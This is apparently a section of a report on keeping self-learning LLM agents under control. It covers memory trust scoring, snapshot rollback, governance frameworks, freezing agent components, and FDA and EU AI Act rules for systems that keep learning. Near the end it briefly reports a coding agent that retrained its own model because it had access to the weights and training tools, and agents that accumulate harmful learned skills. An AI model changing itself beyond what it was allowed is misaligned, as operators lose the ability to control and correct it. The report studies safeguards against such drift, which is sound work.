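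An agent's memory system can also weigh how much evidence supports each lesson. A lesson that helped the one time it was used has a perfect record but deserves less trust than one that helped 97 times out of 100. A simple correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, giving estimates of 2/3 for the first lesson and 98/102, or 96%, for the second. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a system called BEAM, in which a small trained model estimates how useful each memory will be for the task at hand and how certain that estimate is. To learn which memories help, BEAM reruns finished tasks with one memory removed at a time.

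BEAM sometimes tries memories that have little evidence behind them, so it can find useful lessons without accepting or rejecting each one outright. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised the average score on five benchmarks from 48.2% without memory to 53.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rose from 48.6% to 54.6%. These averages don't show how many tasks the agent failed because of a memory. BEAM also needs feedback on whether each attempt succeeded, which a refund agent often doesn't get.

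### Saved versions and rollback

If an agent learns a bad lesson, the operator needs a way to undo it. ChronoMem, by Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), saves a snapshot of the whole memory every time the agent writes to it. A user can restore a snapshot by its number or by describing it in ordinary words, and the agent then reads only that version. In tests on long conversations, agents with ChronoMem were better at answering as if the later updates had never happened than agents that were only told to ignore them. Some commercial tools have narrower versions. For example, Google's Vertex AI can restore an earlier version of a single memory, and OpenAI's software for building agents can remove recent items from a conversation.

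Restoring an earlier snapshot of the agent's memory doesn't reverse refunds that the agent has already paid. It also discards good lessons. If the shop discovers in June that a note from March is harmful, going back to the March snapshot also removes three months of useful notes.

Deleting only the bad note keeps the useful ones, but it may not undo the damage. After round 5, Shang and colleagues removed the eight skills they had identified as harmful from their unchecked agent. This recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points the agent had lost since round 3. Also removing every skill derived from those eight recovered 6.7 points. They conclude that the damage is irreversible, but that conclusion applies only to deleting skills from the current collection. Restoring a saved copy from round 3 would have brought back the agent that scored 62%, since that copy contains nothing written later. The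 operator could then run an acceptance test on the later skills and add back those that pass. A method such as DriftGuard could help find the harmful ones.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, by Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), proposes combining several of these measures in a framework called SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory). They have not tested the design. Before the agent saves a note, the software checks whether it contradicts a protected set of core facts. Before the agent reads a note, the software checks that it is recent enough and that the current user may see it. A permanent log keeps the original observations, and the software regularly corrects the memory against this log.

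Lam and colleagues argue that these corrections limit how far a memory can drift. If an agent makes 1,000 updates and the software repairs the memory after every 50, then errors from at most about 50 updates can build up. The argument assumes that each repair works, which is hard to achieve. The check for contradictions would also miss many bad lessons, such as "escalate refund requests for damaged kitchenware", because they don't contradict any fact. A strict check can also block true updates. For example, if a customer's address is a protected fact, the check could reject the new address when the customer moves. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this danger and list experiments that would measure the benefits and drawbacks.

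### Freezing some parts while others learn

An operator can also limit which parts of the agent may change. The shop could let its refund agent learn product details and search procedures while keeping the refund limits, the confirmation rule and the model's weights fixed. The agent can still learn a bad search procedure, but it can't learn to pay more than the limit.

Another method called *PACE* (2026) takes this approach with small models. It keeps the weights fixed, lets the agent revise its prompt often, and changes the agent's control logic (the program that decides which step comes next) less often and within limits. Accuracy rose by up to 9.2%, and the combination did better than changing only the prompt or only the control logic. An agent can therefore improve with its weights frozen, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much harm the limits prevented.

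Freezing one part of an agent doesn't guarantee that its behaviour stays the same. In Tallam's experiment, restoring the original self-description left most of the behaviour change in place because the agent's memory remained. The operator also has to enforce the freeze with permissions. Irregular's coding agent retrained its own model because it had access to the weights and the training tools.

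### Rules that allow planned changes

Regulators of medical devices have faced a similar problem. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. Under that rule, software that learns would either need constant reviews or have to stop learning. Since December 2022, US law has let the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan for the FDA to authorise along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

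The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. It should also state whether the changes happen automatically and whether they will be the same on every device or may vary between hospitals. A manufacturer whose devices learn separately would have to consider history variance as well as the average effect of learning.

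Such a plan could include an acceptance test whose tasks, error limit and largest acceptable loss are set in advance. Writing a plan would be much harder for an agent that may store whatever it finds useful, because nobody could list the changes beforehand.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems that screen job applicants, but probably not a shop's refund agent. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

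Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also take measures against any such feedback loops. A refund agent that learns from its own escalations has this kind of loop. The Act lets the developer choose the remedy.

The FDA's scheme is already in use. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a provider that relies on either article should check which date now applies to its system.
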